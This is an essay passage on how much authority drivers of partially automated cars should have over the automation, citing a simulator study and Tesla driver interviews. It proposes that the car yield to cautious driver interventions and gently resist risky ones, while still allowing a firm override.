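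The main argument for giving drivers authority is that they sometimes know better than the car. In every automated drive of the simulator experiment, the driver had to overrule the car to prevent a collision. A car that resisted drivers whenever its software disagreed would have resisted them there too, because the failure that steered it towards the motorcyclist would also have made it register the path as clear. Limits on drivers would therefore do the most damage when drivers most needed to intervene.

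Responsibility is another reason to let the driver overrule the car. The driver of a level 2 car is responsible for its traffic violations, and it would be unfair to blame someone for a manoeuvre that the car wouldn't let them stop. George and colleagues cite earlier research in which people did blame drivers of partially automated cars for crashes they couldn't reasonably have avoided. This argument is much weaker at level 4, where nobody has to be ready to drive, so there is less reason for the car to yield to a passenger who grabs the wheel.

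But the experiment included only failures of the automation, so it gives no evidence about cases where the software is right and the driver is wrong. George and colleagues say future studies should test such cases. The Tesla interviews suggest that they are common enough to matter. One driver hadn't noticed that the car in front had stopped, and emergency braking prevented a crash. Another checked the blind spot after a warning and found a car veering into their lane. A driver who has been looking at the scenery for ten minutes is also poorly placed to judge what a cyclist will do next.

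The driver's authority also affects people who never agreed to it. Someone who risks only their own safety has a strong claim to decide, but a driver who squeezes past a bicycle puts most of the risk on the cyclist. George and colleagues recommend that designers make interventions effortless. That is good advice when the driver wants to cancel the pass, but it also makes it just as easy for a driver to insist on passing before the bend.

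A designer could treat these two interventions differently without guessing what either driver is thinking. The car could yield at once when the driver brakes, drops back or gives the cyclist more room, and resist when the driver narrows the gap or pulls out towards traffic the car has detected. The cautious driver would then have full authority, and the hurried driver would have to push against a force that signals the problem. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's fictional cars similarly overruled their drivers, but this car's resistance could start gently.

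Such a rule needs exceptions, because moving away from the cyclist may mean moving towards a lorry, and hard braking may surprise the driver behind. It also depends on detection, since a car should have a stronger basis for resisting the driver when it has detected a person in its path than when it has merely detected no reason for the driver's swerve. Even a positive detection can be wrong, and Tesla drivers have experienced their cars braking for nothing. Resisting because of a phantom cyclist usually just delays the overtake, but resisting a driver who is swerving to avoid a real one could kill somebody.

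A level 2 car should probably let the driver override its resistance with a firm, sustained push. A driver determined to frighten a cyclist could still do so, as in any ordinary car. But the resistance would give a merely impatient driver a second to reconsider, and a record of it would help investigators establish that the driver had felt the warning and overridden it.
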